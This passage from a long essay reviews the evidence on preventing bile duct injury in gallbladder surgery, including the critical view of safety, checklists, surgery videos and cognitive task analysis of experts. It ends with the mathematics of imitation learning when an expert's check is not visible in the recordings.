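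Only five of the patients in this analysis had a duct injury. Four of the injuries, including both cuts through a main duct, happened when the surgeon had not achieved the view. But the researchers had excluded 35 operations in which the surgeon switched to open surgery, including five in which a duct injury prompted the switch. Counting those five could have strengthened the result or eliminated it, depending on whether the surgeons had achieved the view.

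In cohort studies, it is also hard to separate the effect of the critical view of safety from the difficulty of the patient. *CRITICAL VIEW OF SAFETY* covers 309 operations by one surgeon, who achieved the view in 79.9% of them, with no surgical complications in that group. The surgeon missed it more often in men and in patients with an acutely inflamed gallbladder. Burns and colleagues found that these same two characteristics raise the odds of injury, by 27% and 74% respectively. If a surgeon gets the view mainly in easier patients, the operations with the view will have fewer injuries even if it offers no protection.

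A randomised trial could solve this problem, but it would have to be very large. Pucher, Brunt and colleagues (2018) calculate in *Outcome trends and safety measures after 30 years of laparoscopic cholecystectomy* that detecting a fall in injuries from 0.3% to 0.15% would take 16,989 patients in each group. A trial of that size would still compare only about 51 injuries with about 25. The Strasbourg department performs roughly 190 operations a year, so it would need nearly 180 years to supply the patients.

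Guidelines are therefore based largely on reasoning and expert opinion. Lunevicius (2022), in *Cholecystectomy*, notes that only two of the 13 recommendations in the 2020 safe cholecystectomy guideline had strong scientific support. Mascagni and colleagues report that the recommendation to pause before clipping relied on expert opinion alone.

The reasoning is good, though. A surgeon who has cleared the triangle and can see behind the gallbladder has removed the usual conditions for the illusion, and Stewart and colleagues found no adequate description of such a dissection in their injury reports. Achieving the view probably prevents some misidentifications. Whether telling surgeons to achieve it also prevents them depends on how many surgeons then do.

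### Have injuries become rarer?

If the recommendation worked on a large scale, injuries should have fallen as surgeons adopted it. Surgeons disagree about whether that happened. Mascagni and colleagues describe the rate as stable and at least three times that of open surgery 30 years ago. Mantke, Hafkesbrink and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of the new "Brandenburg Acute Bile Duct (BABD) injury classification" system*, conclude that the laparoscopic operation no longer carries extra risk, provided surgeons follow the safety criteria.

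Both papers cite Pucher and colleagues, whose review can support either position. It pooled 151 studies and found that reported injuries fell from 0.69% in 1994–1999 to 0.22% in 2010–2014. When the reviewers adjusted for differences between the studies, such as the country and the share of urgent operations, they found no significant trend over time. They also found signs of publication bias and mention a Japanese national survey in which the rate stayed at about 0.66% for a decade. The fall may be real, but it could reflect which hospitals published their results.

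Sweden has a registry that covers more than 90% of its gallbladder removals, which largely avoids that problem. Mirzaei, Bergenfeldt and colleagues (2026) used its data in *Incidence, Risk Factors, and Time Trends for Bile Leakage After Cholecystectomy* and found that the rate of bile leaks held steady at about 1.1% between 2006 and 2019. Over the same years, emergency operations grew from 28% to 44% of the total and patients became sicker, so surgery may have improved even though the rate stayed flat. But only 4% of the leaks came from major duct injuries, and the researchers excluded patients whose injury the surgeon noticed during the operation. The result therefore mostly reflects leaks from the cystic duct stump and small ducts in the liver bed, which the critical view is not mainly meant to prevent.

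More recently, many surgeons have begun to operate from a console through a robot, which gives them a magnified image and steadier instruments. The better image does not help much if the surgeon has not cleared away the tissue that hides the duct. In *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, the injury rate was 0.72% in robotic operations and 0.23% in laparoscopic ones, and the ratio was about three to one even in low-risk patients. Surgeons still learning to use the robot may account for some of the gap. In *Robotic Cholecystectomy*, a white paper for SAGES, Porter, Jorge and colleagues suspect that the better image gives surgeons a false sense of security and that many skip the critical view. They call this view an anatomic checkpoint, and few public videos of robotic operations show it.

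### The surgical safety checklist

Hospitals have more experience with another required check, the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist. The team stops before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating theatre, and confirms details such as the patient's identity, the planned operation, allergies and the count of instruments. The standard list doesn't include a check of which duct the surgeon is about to cut.

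In an early study, *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals around the world introduced the list. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and complications from 11% to 7%. Like the Strasbourg study, this one had no control group, and the hospitals had volunteered.

In 2010, Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) examined more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted one. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The data were compatible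 with up to a fifth fewer deaths, so the checklist may still prevent some deaths, but they rule out anything like the halving in the first study.

The hospitals had reported almost universal use of the checklist. In an editorial published with the study, the patient safety researcher Lucian Leape argued that many teams had probably not really used it. A hospital can meet a reporting requirement by ticking the boxes, and three months is a short time to change how a team talks.

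A Dutch study partly supports this explanation. Van Klei, Hoff and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of the Introduction of the WHO "Surgical Safety Checklist" on In-Hospital Mortality*, compared outcomes for more than 25,000 patients at a university hospital before and after it introduced the checklist. The adjusted odds of death fell by more than half when staff completed the whole checklist, but did not improve when they completed only part of it or none. But teams are more likely to skip a checklist in a desperate emergency, so this comparison has the same weakness as the cohort studies of the critical view.

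The best recent evidence for gallbladder surgery is also observational. The GlobalSurg Collaborative (2026), in *Safety and equity in scaling minimally invasive surgery worldwide in 109 countries*, followed 52,187 patients. The odds of complications specific to the operation were 13% lower in hospitals that had adopted safety and communication strategies for use during surgery, and 22% lower in those with on-site simulation training. These complications included many besides duct injuries, and hospitals that invest in such strategies or training are probably careful in other ways too.

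### Pointing and calling

Japanese railways use a ritual that is harder to do absent-mindedly. Train drivers point at each signal they approach and call out what it shows, and conductors and platform staff do the same with doors and gauges. In a laboratory experiment at Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute in the mid-1990s, people doing a simple button-pressing task made 2.38 errors per 100 actions when they worked silently and 0.38 when they pointed and called. Mascagni and colleagues cite later research on the method as a reason for having their surgeons point and speak.

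The comparison is limited because pressing the wrong button in a dull task is a lapse of attention, whereas the surgeons on Way's tapes were paying attention and saw the wrong thing. A surgeon under the same illusion could point at the common bile duct, call out "cystic duct" and feel more certain than before.

What the surgeon has to call out therefore matters. In Strasbourg, surgeons were supposed to call out the three criteria, not the name of the duct. To say honestly that the triangle is clear, a surgeon has to look at the triangle, where any contradicting evidence would be. A surgeon who is asked "Is this the cystic duct?" can just repeat the belief that needs testing.

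### When a ritual becomes a form

A required check is more likely to force a real test when the correct response depends on the state of the world, because a person who has not looked will sometimes give the wrong answer. For example, a driver has to look at a signal to call out its colour correctly every time, but anyone can tick a box marked "anatomy confirmed" without looking.

Someone else must also be able to notice the wrong answer. Sgaramella and colleagues' auditor rejected the surgeon's claim in only nine of 712 operations, whereas El Sayed and colleagues found false claims in half of the operations before training. The Italian surgeons knew that they had to send a picture. They may also have chosen which operations to enter, since the 30 departments each did more than 100 a year. In Jordan, residents operated with a consultant present and paused before cutting every time, while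 consultants paused in 59% of their own operations.

When a senior colleague says "the triangle is clear" and the assistant sees that it is not, rank can make it hard for the assistant to object, and the senior colleague can still overrule the objection. The assistant may also share the illusion, since both are looking at the same screen. A reviewer who scores a photograph the next day is more independent but is too late to stop the cut.

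Finally, a required check prevents the error only if people act on a failed result. A train driver needs no courage to stop at a red signal. A surgeon who cannot get the view faces a longer operation and perhaps an unfamiliar procedure, while past experience suggests that the tube is almost certainly the right one. At three injuries per 1,000 operations, a surgeon who ignores the missing view will usually go years without injuring a patient. Each good outcome makes the pause feel more like a formality, which may be partly why the rate in Strasbourg fell back from 70%.

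## What do operation videos and experts' own accounts leave out?

Some surgeons who post gallbladder operations on YouTube state that they achieved the critical view of safety. An engineer looking for demonstrations that include the check might well start with those videos. In *Are YouTube Videos a Reliable Training Method for Safe Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy?*, Manatakis, Mylonakis and colleagues (2021) examined whether the claims were true.

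The researchers searched YouTube in May 2020 and kept the 30 most viewed videos of operations described as achieving the view, leaving out lectures, animations and material from professional societies. Three consultants jointly scored each video on the six-point scale, with five as the pass mark. Nine videos (30%) failed, including four of the six showing operations on acutely inflamed gallbladders. The videos had between 331 and 58,541 views, and the researchers found no association between passing and the number of views, likes or dislikes. A sample of 30 could reveal only a strong association, but Manatakis and colleagues cite an analysis of 139 YouTube videos with the same result.

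Ten surgical trainees then took a training module on the view, scored the same videos and said whether they would cut the duct and artery. A score below five means the surgeon should dissect further or bail out, so the score should have determined the answer. In 45 of the 300 ratings (15%), the answer contradicted the score, and in 43 of those the trainee would have cut despite giving a failing score. The trainees gave 137 failing scores and would have cut in almost a third of those cases.

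Four of the ten trainees produced most of the contradictions, and answering "yes" on a form is easier than cutting a real duct. The trainees watched each video until the surgeon made the cut, which may have made cutting look like the normal next step. Still, these trainees had learned to inspect and grade the anatomy without using the grade to decide whether to cut, so their inspection did not serve as a check.

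### Recordings of ordinary operations

The pass rate is usually far lower in videos that were not selected for the view. Manatakis and colleagues cite earlier studies of online videos in which the rate ranged from 10% to 28%.

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Critical view of safety in laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, collected 169 videos through a competition in Sichuan, China. The 124 surgeons came from 67 hospitals and submitted operations they considered good. Software scored the videos and three experts corrected the results. Excluding nine operations that went straight to a bailout, surgeons achieved the critical view of safety in 18 of 99 operations without marked inflammation (18%) and in 6 of 61 with it (10%). Over half of the videos clearly showed two structures entering the gallbladder. But surgeons fully cleared the triangle in fewer than three in ten, and fully separated the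 lower gallbladder from the liver in fewer than one in five.

Many of these surgeons did not know what the check consisted of. Of the 105 who gave valid answers to a questionnaire, 85 understood the basic concept of the view, but only five could pick out its three criteria from ten pieces of safety advice without a mistake. Surgeons who misunderstood the criteria were more likely to score badly on their videos.

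The same software divided each operation into phases, including "idle time", when nothing moved in the abdomen or the camera pointed elsewhere. Median idle time was 2.7 minutes in operations without marked inflammation and 8.2 minutes in the others. The surgical team probably spent some of that time cleaning the lens or changing instruments, but may have spent some of it working out the anatomy, so deleting pauses could remove checks here too.

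A more recent study found a much higher rate. Alvarez Tiburcio, Gonzalez Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Safety and Errors in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, reviewed 106 operations by 11 surgical teams at private hospitals in Veracruz, Mexico, and judged the view satisfactory in 58 (54.7%). They excluded operations that switched to open surgery and recordings too poor to assess, which may have raised the figure.

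The reviewers in Veracruz also counted errors, using a system that treats a repeated or extra step as a procedural error. Of the 705 errors they recorded in 3,180 steps, nearly all were procedural, mostly repeated or extra steps, and very few involved clumsy handling. Alvarez Tiburcio and colleagues suggest that surgeons repeated many of the steps to adapt to difficult anatomy. If so, a surgeon who went back for a second look behind the gallbladder could score worse than one who did not, and a dataset limited to operations with few errors would contain fewer second looks.

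| Videos | Number | Surgeon achieved the view | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, surgeon claims the view | 30 | 70% | Manatakis and colleagues |
| YouTube, Vimeo and the SAGES library | 40 | 12.5% | Manatakis and colleagues |
| Stanford University study of 31 surgeons | 1,051 | 9% | Jin and colleagues |
| Database from south-west China | 415 | 5% | Jin and colleagues |
| Sichuan competition, little inflammation | 99 | 18% | Jin and colleagues |
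| Sichuan competition, marked inflammation | 61 | 10% | Jin and colleagues |
| Private hospitals in Veracruz | 106 | 55% | Alvarez Tiburcio and colleagues |

The researchers used different scoring rules and selected their videos differently, so averaging these rates would be meaningless. But in five of the seven rows, surgeons achieved the view in fewer than 20% of operations. A policy that imitates those recordings would be trained mostly on examples of surgeons cutting after an incomplete view.

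### Why practised skill is hard to report

The obvious remedy is to ask surgeons what they check. But a surgeon who does check may be unable to say how.

Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, explain this with psychology's distinction between declarative and procedural knowledge. Declarative knowledge is facts that a person can hold in mind and state. Procedural knowledge is knowing how to do something, and it includes mental skills as well as movements. With years of practice, people turn declarative knowledge into procedural knowledge. The steps blend together and run faster than conscious thought, so the expert can no longer access them one by one. A learner driver can list the steps in changing gear because they have to think about each one. After ten years, the same person changes gear while talking and would have trouble saying what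 their left foot did.

Experts can also have trouble describing a cue. For *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques* (2015), Zupanc, Burgess-Limerick and colleagues recorded 20 specialists examining the bowel with a colonoscope, a long flexible camera. The recordings showed the specialist from two cameras, the view inside the bowel, and the shape of the instrument. Even so, the researchers had to ask how the specialists knew that a loop in the instrument had straightened. One described feeling the tension go, saying "it's almost like it clunks". Another noticed a loop forming because the picture no longer moved in step with the instrument. The recordings contained that second cue, but a viewer who did not know to compare the two movements could easily miss it.

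### Cognitive task analysis, step by step

Cognitive task analysis covers structured methods for drawing out the decisions, cues and checks behind expert performance. More than 100 such methods exist, according to *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation*. Surgical researchers combine them in different ways, but the main stages are similar.

*Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* (Campioni-Norman, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure agreed by a European and an American surgical society. The first step is to choose experts, ideally surgeons with registries or publications showing excellent results. Two to four of these experts watch videos by several surgeons and break the operation into phases and steps, which gives the interviewer an outline to work through.

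Interviewers don't need to question experts at length about every step. Joeres, Schindele and colleagues (2019), in *How well do software assistants for minimally invasive partial nephrectomy*, gave nine surgeons a list of 46 steps in an operation to remove a kidney tumour. They asked each surgeon to mark the most challenging and the most risky steps, then concentrated their questions on two or three steps per surgeon.

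In a critical-incident interview, the expert recounts a particular case, often one that nearly went wrong. Asking about last month's difficult gallbladder operation can bring up the moment when the surgeon became uneasy and what caused it, whereas a general question such as "How do you identify the duct?" tends to get the textbook answer. Zupanc and colleagues describe an earlier project in which researchers reviewed incidents with 27 surgeons and listed 150 non-technical skills, which they then reduced to 14.

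Researchers can also have the expert think aloud, either while operating or while watching a recording. St-Martin (2014), in *Exploring a New Methodological Approach for Capturing the 'Slowing Down' Moments*, showed edited videos of six gallbladder removals to ten surgeons who had each performed more than 250 such operations, and had them talk as if they were observing in the operating theatre. The study looked for moments of "slowing down", when a surgeon responds to a warning sign by paying closer attention. Some of these moments would have been hard or impossible to find any other way. For example, a surgeon may notice an important structure and deliberately keep away from it without doing anything an observer could see.

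Interviewers then use probes, which are follow-up questions about cues, alternatives and errors. *Understanding the Cognitive Demands, Skills, and Assessment Approaches for Endotracheal Intubation*, a study of placing breathing tubes, includes a probe about what the expert sees or feels that shows the instrument is in the right position. Joeres and colleagues prepared a list of 340 decisions a surgeon might have to make during the kidney operation. They read out the ones for the step under discussion, and the surgeon said whether each was a real decision and what information helped to make it.

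Finally, the researchers compare the experts' accounts and build a protocol. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, did this for cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through a cut in the front of the neck. They interviewed six trauma surgeons separately about the steps, the decisions and the conditions for choosing each alternative. Each surgeon corrected a write-up of their own interview. The researchers then merged the six versions and sent the result to all six for further correction. Campioni-Norman and colleagues recommend more interviews, typically over 15, followed by rounds of anonymous-style voting known as a Delphi process. The experts individually rate every item as mandatory, optional or prohibited until agreement reaches a suggested threshold of 70%.

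Sullivan and colleagues spent about 30 hours analyzing one procedure. In the joint framework, the stages from task analysis to voting take a total of eight to eleven months.

*Expert Intraoperative Judgment and Decision-Making*, by Madani, Watanabe and colleagues, analysed how surgeons establish the critical view during gallbladder removal, drawing on ten interviews, nine operations and 18 published sources. It identified 108 elements of expert performance, of which 26 were actions, 47 were decisions and 35 concerned awareness of the situation, such as recognising what one is looking at. By this count, about three-quarters of the elements were mental, and a policy trained to copy movements would directly learn only the remaining quarter.

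### How much surgeons leave out

Sullivan and colleagues measured the omissions by filming three surgeons, all regarded in their department as outstanding teachers, as they taught a colonoscopy to junior doctors. The researchers told them to think aloud and describe the steps and decisions as thoroughly as possible. An investigator then went through the videos with each surgeon and asked probing questions. From these interviews the team listed 26 essential steps and, separately, the decision points, then counted how many of each the surgeons had mentioned while teaching.

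| Share mentioned while teaching | Surgeon A | Surgeon B | Surgeon C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps: what to do | 61% | 46% | 50% |
| Steps: how to do it | 50% | 30% | 26% |
| Decisions | 43% | 25% | 38% |

The decisions on the list include how hard one can push without causing harm and whether the bowel is clean enough to examine. Surgeons may have omitted some decisions because their case didn't require them. Each surgeon taught only one filmed case, and a surgeon whose patient has no polyps doesn't need to choose between two tools for removing one. A single analyst also drew the reference list from the same three surgeons, so an item that mattered to one of them could count as an omission by another.

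A later study, *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), improved the reference list. Researchers filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, then interviewed them and three other surgeons and established a list of 46 items. While teaching, the experts left out an average of 51% of the 27 actions, 71% of the 14 items of clinical knowledge and 73% of the five decisions. On average, each expert mentioned one or two of the decisions.

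The experts covered 44% of the list when they described the procedure unprompted and 66% when prompted with questions. The average expert still left out a third of the items, which is the main argument for interviewing several people.

In a training course description titled *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, Yates, Feldon and Clark give a similar figure of about 70% for decisions in complex tasks generally. Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) also note in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* that experts in many fields leave out judgements and decisions. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because each of the two surgical studies filmed only three teachers at one university and neither covered gallbladder removal. But in both studies, good teachers who were trying to be complete left out most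 of their decisions. Engineers who hope to train models on surgeons' narration should expect similar gaps.

### Does teaching the missing steps help?

If cognitive task analysis recovers useful knowledge, people who learn from its results should perform better. Campbell and colleagues randomly assigned 26 medical students and junior surgeons to two versions of a cricothyrotomy course. Both versions included a lecture, a demonstration and guided practice on a model. For 12 of the trainees, the slides, the instructor's script and a practice aid came from the interviews with the six surgeons. Assessors who did not know which version each trainee had taken then watched everyone perform the procedure. Trainees who took the interview-based course averaged 17.75 out of 19, and the others averaged 15.14.

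The two groups did about equally well on a written test, so the benefit showed up only in what the trainees did. But the researchers had built the scoring checklist from the same interviews as the course, which gave the group that took the course an advantage. One of the interviewed surgeons also taught that group, while the other group had a different teacher.

The checklist includes several checks that a video might miss. The trainee has to confirm the site of the cut by touch, test the cuff of the breathing tube beforehand, and look for carbon dioxide coming back through the tube, which indicates that the tube is in the airway. Trainees earned a point for looking for carbon dioxide, but the checklist has no item for reacting correctly when none appears. The trial therefore shows that people can learn to include a check, but not whether they would act on the result.

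Kelc, Vogrin and Kelc (2020), in *Cognitive training for the prevention of skill decay*, describe a randomised trial in hip replacement where this kind of training also led to faster procedures, fewer errors and more accurate positioning of the artificial socket. Such benefits may come from careful course design rather than from the content. *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts* tried to separate the two influences by analysing the teaching material from an experiment. The more specific content from the interviews explained more of the benefit than the way the designers had presented it.

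In a randomised trial, practising surgeons' judgement improved after they took modules on specific ways to avoid duct injuries in gallbladder surgery (Weis, Brunt and Madani, 2023, *SAGES safe cholecystectomy modules improve practicing surgeons' judgment*). This supports teaching the reasoning explicitly, although better judgement in a study may not lead to fewer injuries.

### A decision table for the moment before the cut

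Suppose an interviewer asks several experts what they look at just before they clip and cut the duct, what they need to see, and what they do if they don't see it. Their answers might produce a table like the one below, which is an illustration and not a clinical protocol. The first three rows follow the SAGES criteria, and the others use clues from Way and colleagues' study of injuries.

| Question | Where the surgeon looks | Finding that allows the cut | What to do otherwise |
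|---|---|---|---|
| Is the triangle clear? | Between the ducts and the liver, from the front and the back | No tissue left that could hide a duct | Dissect further, or bail out if that would be dangerous |
| Is the lower third of the gallbladder off the liver? | Behind the gallbladder | Part of the cystic plate is visible and nothing crosses the gap | Keep separating, and trace anything that crosses |
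| How many structures enter the gallbladder? | Both sides of the gallbladder | Exactly two | Trace every structure before clipping any of them |
| How wide is the tube? | The tube next to an open clip | The clip would reach right across | Suspect the common bile duct and take a cholangiogram |
| Where does the tube run lower down? | Towards the duodenum, without dissecting further | It does not pass behind the duodenum | Suspect the common bile duct and call a colleague |
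| If there is a cholangiogram, where did the dye go? | The X-ray | Down to the gut and up into the liver | Do not cut, and find the missing ducts |

Suppose fibrous tissue hides a patient's cystic duct, so the common bile duct seems to run straight into the gallbladder. A surgeon who follows the table finds that the triangle is not clear and keeps dissecting. This may expose the fork in the duct, with one branch heading up to the liver. The surgeon now sees three structures instead of the expected two and does not clip. If the tissue is too inflamed to clear, the surgeon bails out without identifying the duct.

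The last column is the most valuable one for a learner. A video of an easy operation can fill in only the first three columns, because every answer permits the cut. An expert can describe the alternatives even if no dangerous case has been filmed.

The table depends on which experts are interviewed, though. Suppose the interviewer had chosen surgeons who identify the duct by its funnel shape. Their table could have only one row, with the question "Does the tube widen into the gallbladder?" and the instruction to clip if it does. The patient with the hidden cystic duct would pass that check.

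Even a good table leaves some of the skill unstated, such as how clear a triangle must be to count as clear. After their training module, the ten trainees who watched the YouTube videos agreed with the consultants on whether the view was adequate in about 70% of cases, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. They agreed least with one another about whether the gallbladder was sufficiently separated from the liver. Skinner, Diller and colleagues (2018), in *Development and application of a multi-modal task analysis to support intelligent tutoring*, argue that cognitive task analysis alone may not capture the perceptual and motor parts of robotic surgery, and extend the method to cover them. Campioni-Norman and colleagues address a similar problem among people who grade surgeons by giving the graders reference videos with scores that experts have agreed on.

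### Where the interviews can go wrong

Experts who cannot remember why they did something may make up a reason. Sullivan and colleagues note that experts make errors when they describe how they do a task, and an expert may not doubt a mistaken explanation. A surgeon watching a replay might point to a landmark that is obvious on the screen but played no part in the decision at the time. Interviewers can make this worse by reading out a sensible precaution and asking whether it is relevant, because it is easy to agree, especially for someone who thinks a careful surgeon should take it.

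Researchers can test some of these statements against video. If a surgeon claims always to inspect the back of the gallbladder, they can check the recordings, and the Strasbourg study has already shown how much written reports can differ from the video. Silent checks are harder to test. Researchers could show the expert two scenes that differ only in the cue the expert mentioned. If the expert would cut in both, the cue probably doesn't influence the decision the way they think it does.

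Using more experts helps compensate for forgetting, but it also reveals disagreement. The ten surgeons in St-Martin's study all watched the same six operations, yet they varied considerably in which moments concerned them. The study raises the possibility that there is no "gold standard" of surgical judgement. If two surgeons out of ten object to a cut, a vote can't show whether they are overcautious or have noticed something the others missed.

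Madani, Watanabe and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring intra-operative decision-making during laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, built this uncertainty into a test based on their earlier analysis. In five of its 12 questions, the video stops and the participant draws on the picture, for example to show where they would start dissecting. Software compares the drawing with those of a panel of experts and gives more credit for areas that more experts chose. Among 39 participants, experienced surgeons scored higher than novices, and scores rose with the number of operations performed, levelling off at about 200 to 250 operations. This is good evidence that the test measures something surgeons acquire with practice. But the score depends on agreement with the panel, so if the panel misread the picture, participants who misread it the same way would score highest.

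Averaging across experts removes individual slips much better than it removes a habit that most of them share. In the Sichuan questionnaire, about 77% of the surgeons said they routinely considered whether two structures were clearly visible, but only 35% routinely considered clearing the triangle, and 26% separating the lower gallbladder from the liver. If these surgeons had voted on which of the three were mandatory and followed their own habits, a 70% threshold would have kept the count of structures and dropped the two steps that make the count trustworthy. However, these surgeons were not chosen for excellence, and a real panel would also read the guidelines.

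It is also hard to know who the experts are. Madani and colleagues required their experts to have performed at least 100 gallbladder removals and to have more than five years of experience. At three duct injuries per 1,000 operations, a surgeon of average safety has about a 74% chance of completing 100 operations without one, and a 47% chance of completing 250. A clean record of that length is therefore weak evidence that the surgeon's way of identifying the duct is sound.

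Interviews are least useful for errors that the expert does not notice. In three-quarters of the injuries that Way and colleagues studied, the surgeon finished the operation without suspecting anything was wrong. If interviewed that evening, such a surgeon would probably have sincerely described identifying the cystic duct, perhaps in detail. Further questions would have drawn out more about the same mistaken belief. Interviews can recover knowledge that experts cannot easily put into words, but these surgeons did not know they had misidentified the duct.

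The rows in the table about the width of the tube and its course behind the duodenum come from reviewing such operations once the injury was known. Surgeons can add such findings to a protocol, and Madani and colleagues used published sources alongside their interviews, which may partly explain how they listed 75 potential errors. Surgeons writing a protocol only from experts' accounts of operations that went well would have had no particular reason to include those two rows.

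## When can an imitator recover a decision whose basis it cannot see?

Suppose an engineer has unlimited recordings of surgeons but cannot interview any of them. Whether a policy can recover the surgeons' decisions from the recordings is largely a mathematical question, and researchers have answered much of it. The answer depends on whether the reason for a decision leaves a trace in what the learner observes. If it doesn't, the learner can match the surgeon only by finding out the missing fact for itself before it takes an action it cannot undo.

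### What behaviour cloning learns from a hidden check

Let o be what the recording shows and v the result of a check that the recording lacks. The expert uses both and takes action a with probability π_E(a | o, v). The learner has only o, so its policy has the form π(a | o). Behaviour cloning chooses the policy with the lowest average −log π(a | o) over the demonstrations.

Consider all the recorded moments that share the same picture o. The expert takes action a in a fraction of them equal to

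p(a | o) = Σ_v P(v | o) π_E(a | o, v),

which is the expert's policy averaged over the check results that can occur with that picture. The learner's average penalty over these moments is −Σ_a p(a | o) log π(a | o). This is the sum of two terms. The first is the entropy of p, which measures how unpredictable the expert's action is from the picture alone. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from p, a measure of mismatch that is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Training can reduce only the mismatch, so the best fit is π = p. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove this result and call it policy averaging. Extra recordings bring the learner closer to the average, which may be far from what the expert would do in a particular case.

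Suppose 100 operations look exactly alike just before the cut. The surgeon cuts in the 90 where a hidden check passes and stops in the 10 where it fails. The best-fitting policy gives cutting a probability of 0.9 every time. Its average penalty is 0.33 (with natural logarithms), and no policy that uses only the picture can do better. A policy that gave cutting a probability of 0.99 would score 0.47, because its penalty for each stop would be so large.

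The learner's errors depend on how it turns probabilities into actions. If it samples from its prediction, on average it cuts in 9 of the 10 unsafe operations and stops unnecessarily in 9 of the 90 safe ones, because it has learned how often surgeons stop but not when. If it always takes the most likely action, it cuts in all 10 unsafe operations. If an editor has removed the stopped operations, every remaining recording ends in a cut, so either kind of learner cuts in all 10 unsafe operations. The training penalty is then zero, and an engineer watching it would see a perfect fit.

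Suppose a visible cue, such as an unusually wide tube, appears in 10 of the 100 operations, and 6 of those 10 are unsafe. The other 4 unsafe operations lack the cue and look the same as 86 safe ones. A learner that takes the most likely action now stops whenever it sees the cue and cuts whenever it doesn't.

| Recordings | How the learner acts | Unsafe cuts (out of 10) | Needless stops (out of 90) |
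|---|---|---|---|
| All look alike | Samples | 9 | 9 |
| All look alike | Takes the likeliest action | 10 | 0 |
| Some show the cue | Samples | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Some show the cue | Takes the likeliest action | 4 | 4 |
| Stopped operations removed, with or without the cue | Either | 10 | 0 |

*Look Before You LEAP* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the observation residual as the part of the penalty that training cannot remove. In this example, the cue lowers the residual from 0.33 to 0.23, and recording the check result would lower it to zero.

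But the cue is unrealistically strong. Suppose the check fails only when the tube is the wrong duct, in about 3 operations per 1,000. A cue that made failure 100 times likelier would raise its chance to 30%, and a learner that takes the likeliest action would still cut. An engineer could make the policy stop at a lower probability of failure, but would have to decide how much risk is acceptable, because the demonstrations don't specify it.

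*Sequential Decision Making with Expert Demonstrations under Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Balazadeh, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2024) suggests using the entropy of expert demonstrations to judge how much hidden factors matter. If experts act differently in situations that look the same, something unrecorded may be influencing them. This test would work on the full set of 100 operations. On the edited set, the entropy is zero, so the test would give no warning in the most dangerous case.

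### Hidden information that does no harm

Some hidden variables make no difference to the result. A surgeon may choose between two equally good clip applicators out of habit, and a learner that chooses at random will do just as well.

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, turn this distinction into a test. They start with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. One variable is the outcome, which measures how well the task went and may be missing from the recordings. They call the expert's performance imitable if the learner can compute, from the recorded data, a policy that gives the same distribution of outcomes as the expert's in every world that fits the diagram.

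If the learner observes everything that influenced the expert's action, behaviour cloning is enough. Otherwise, the engineer deletes the arrows leading out of the action in a causal diagram, so that any remaining link between action and outcome must come from shared causes. The engineer then looks for a set of observed variables that blocks this link. If such a set exists, the learner can match the expert's performance by copying the expert's average action given those variables. If none exists, the engineer cannot guarantee success from the diagram. Zhang and colleagues call this test the π-backdoor criterion and prove that it is necessary and sufficient.

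One example uses highway videos filmed by drones. They show the positions and speeds of the cars, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the human driver uses. In a simplified version where every variable is yes or no, the driver always acts correctly and a clone of the driver is right half the time. If the light influenced the driver but had no bearing on the outcome, the clone would do as well as the driver.

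An X-ray on an unrecorded screen is like the tail light, because the anatomy it shows both influences the surgeon's decision and determines whether the cut is harmful. The operation fails the test unless the recorded picture shows the same anatomy.

Imitation can still be useful when a problem fails the test, because the test covers every world compatible with the diagram, including the worst. Zhang and colleagues show that the actual numbers in the data sometimes make imitation possible where the diagram alone does not. Passing the test also has limits, because the learner then matches all of the expert's outcomes, including injuries.

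### Car horns and later corrections

An operation involves many actions, and Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2021) extend the test to sequences in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*. Their first example is a driver who reacts to car horns but is recorded by cameras without microphones. In their toy model, the positions of cars in front, behind and to the side determine whether a horn sounds. A learner with cameras in all three directions can infer from the traffic when the driver would have heard a horn and imitate the driver perfectly. Without the side cameras, every policy is right only half the time.

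The same reasoning applies to a silent video of an operation in which the assistant warns that the triangle is not clear. The triangle is visible, so a learner could connect the surgeon's pause with the tissue that prompted the warning. If the assistant is instead reading out an X-ray result, the learner has no such evidence.

Testing each action separately is not enough in a sequence, because the learner will also perform the later actions, with less information than the expert had. The sequential test therefore works backwards from the last action and assumes that the learner performs every action after the one being tested. This can also help the learner, because an action that fails when tested separately may not affect the outcome if a later action makes up for the error. For example, a robot that starts clearing tissue in an unhelpful place can move to a better one. A surgeon may be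 able to repair a cut duct, but no later action in the operation can return it to its original state.

More observations can make an imitator worse. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) simulated an ant-like robot in a maze. The expert knew which way the robot faced, while the learner had a compass that the wind disturbed. During training, the compass reading correlated with the expert's turns, so ordinary imitators relied on it and drove into walls when the wind changed. This is related to causal confusion, in which a learner relies on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it.

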